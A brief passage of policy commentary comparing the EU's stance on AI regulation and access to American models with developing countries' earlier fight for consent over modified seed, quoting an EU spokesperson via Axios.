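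Powerful allies would probably matter too. Developing countries won a consent requirement for modified seed with the EU largely on their side. In AI, the EU can rely on its own law and market, and it is seeking access to American models. It might take a different view if a foreign supplier tried to make it weaken that law. An EU spokesperson told Axios that the bloc's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation".
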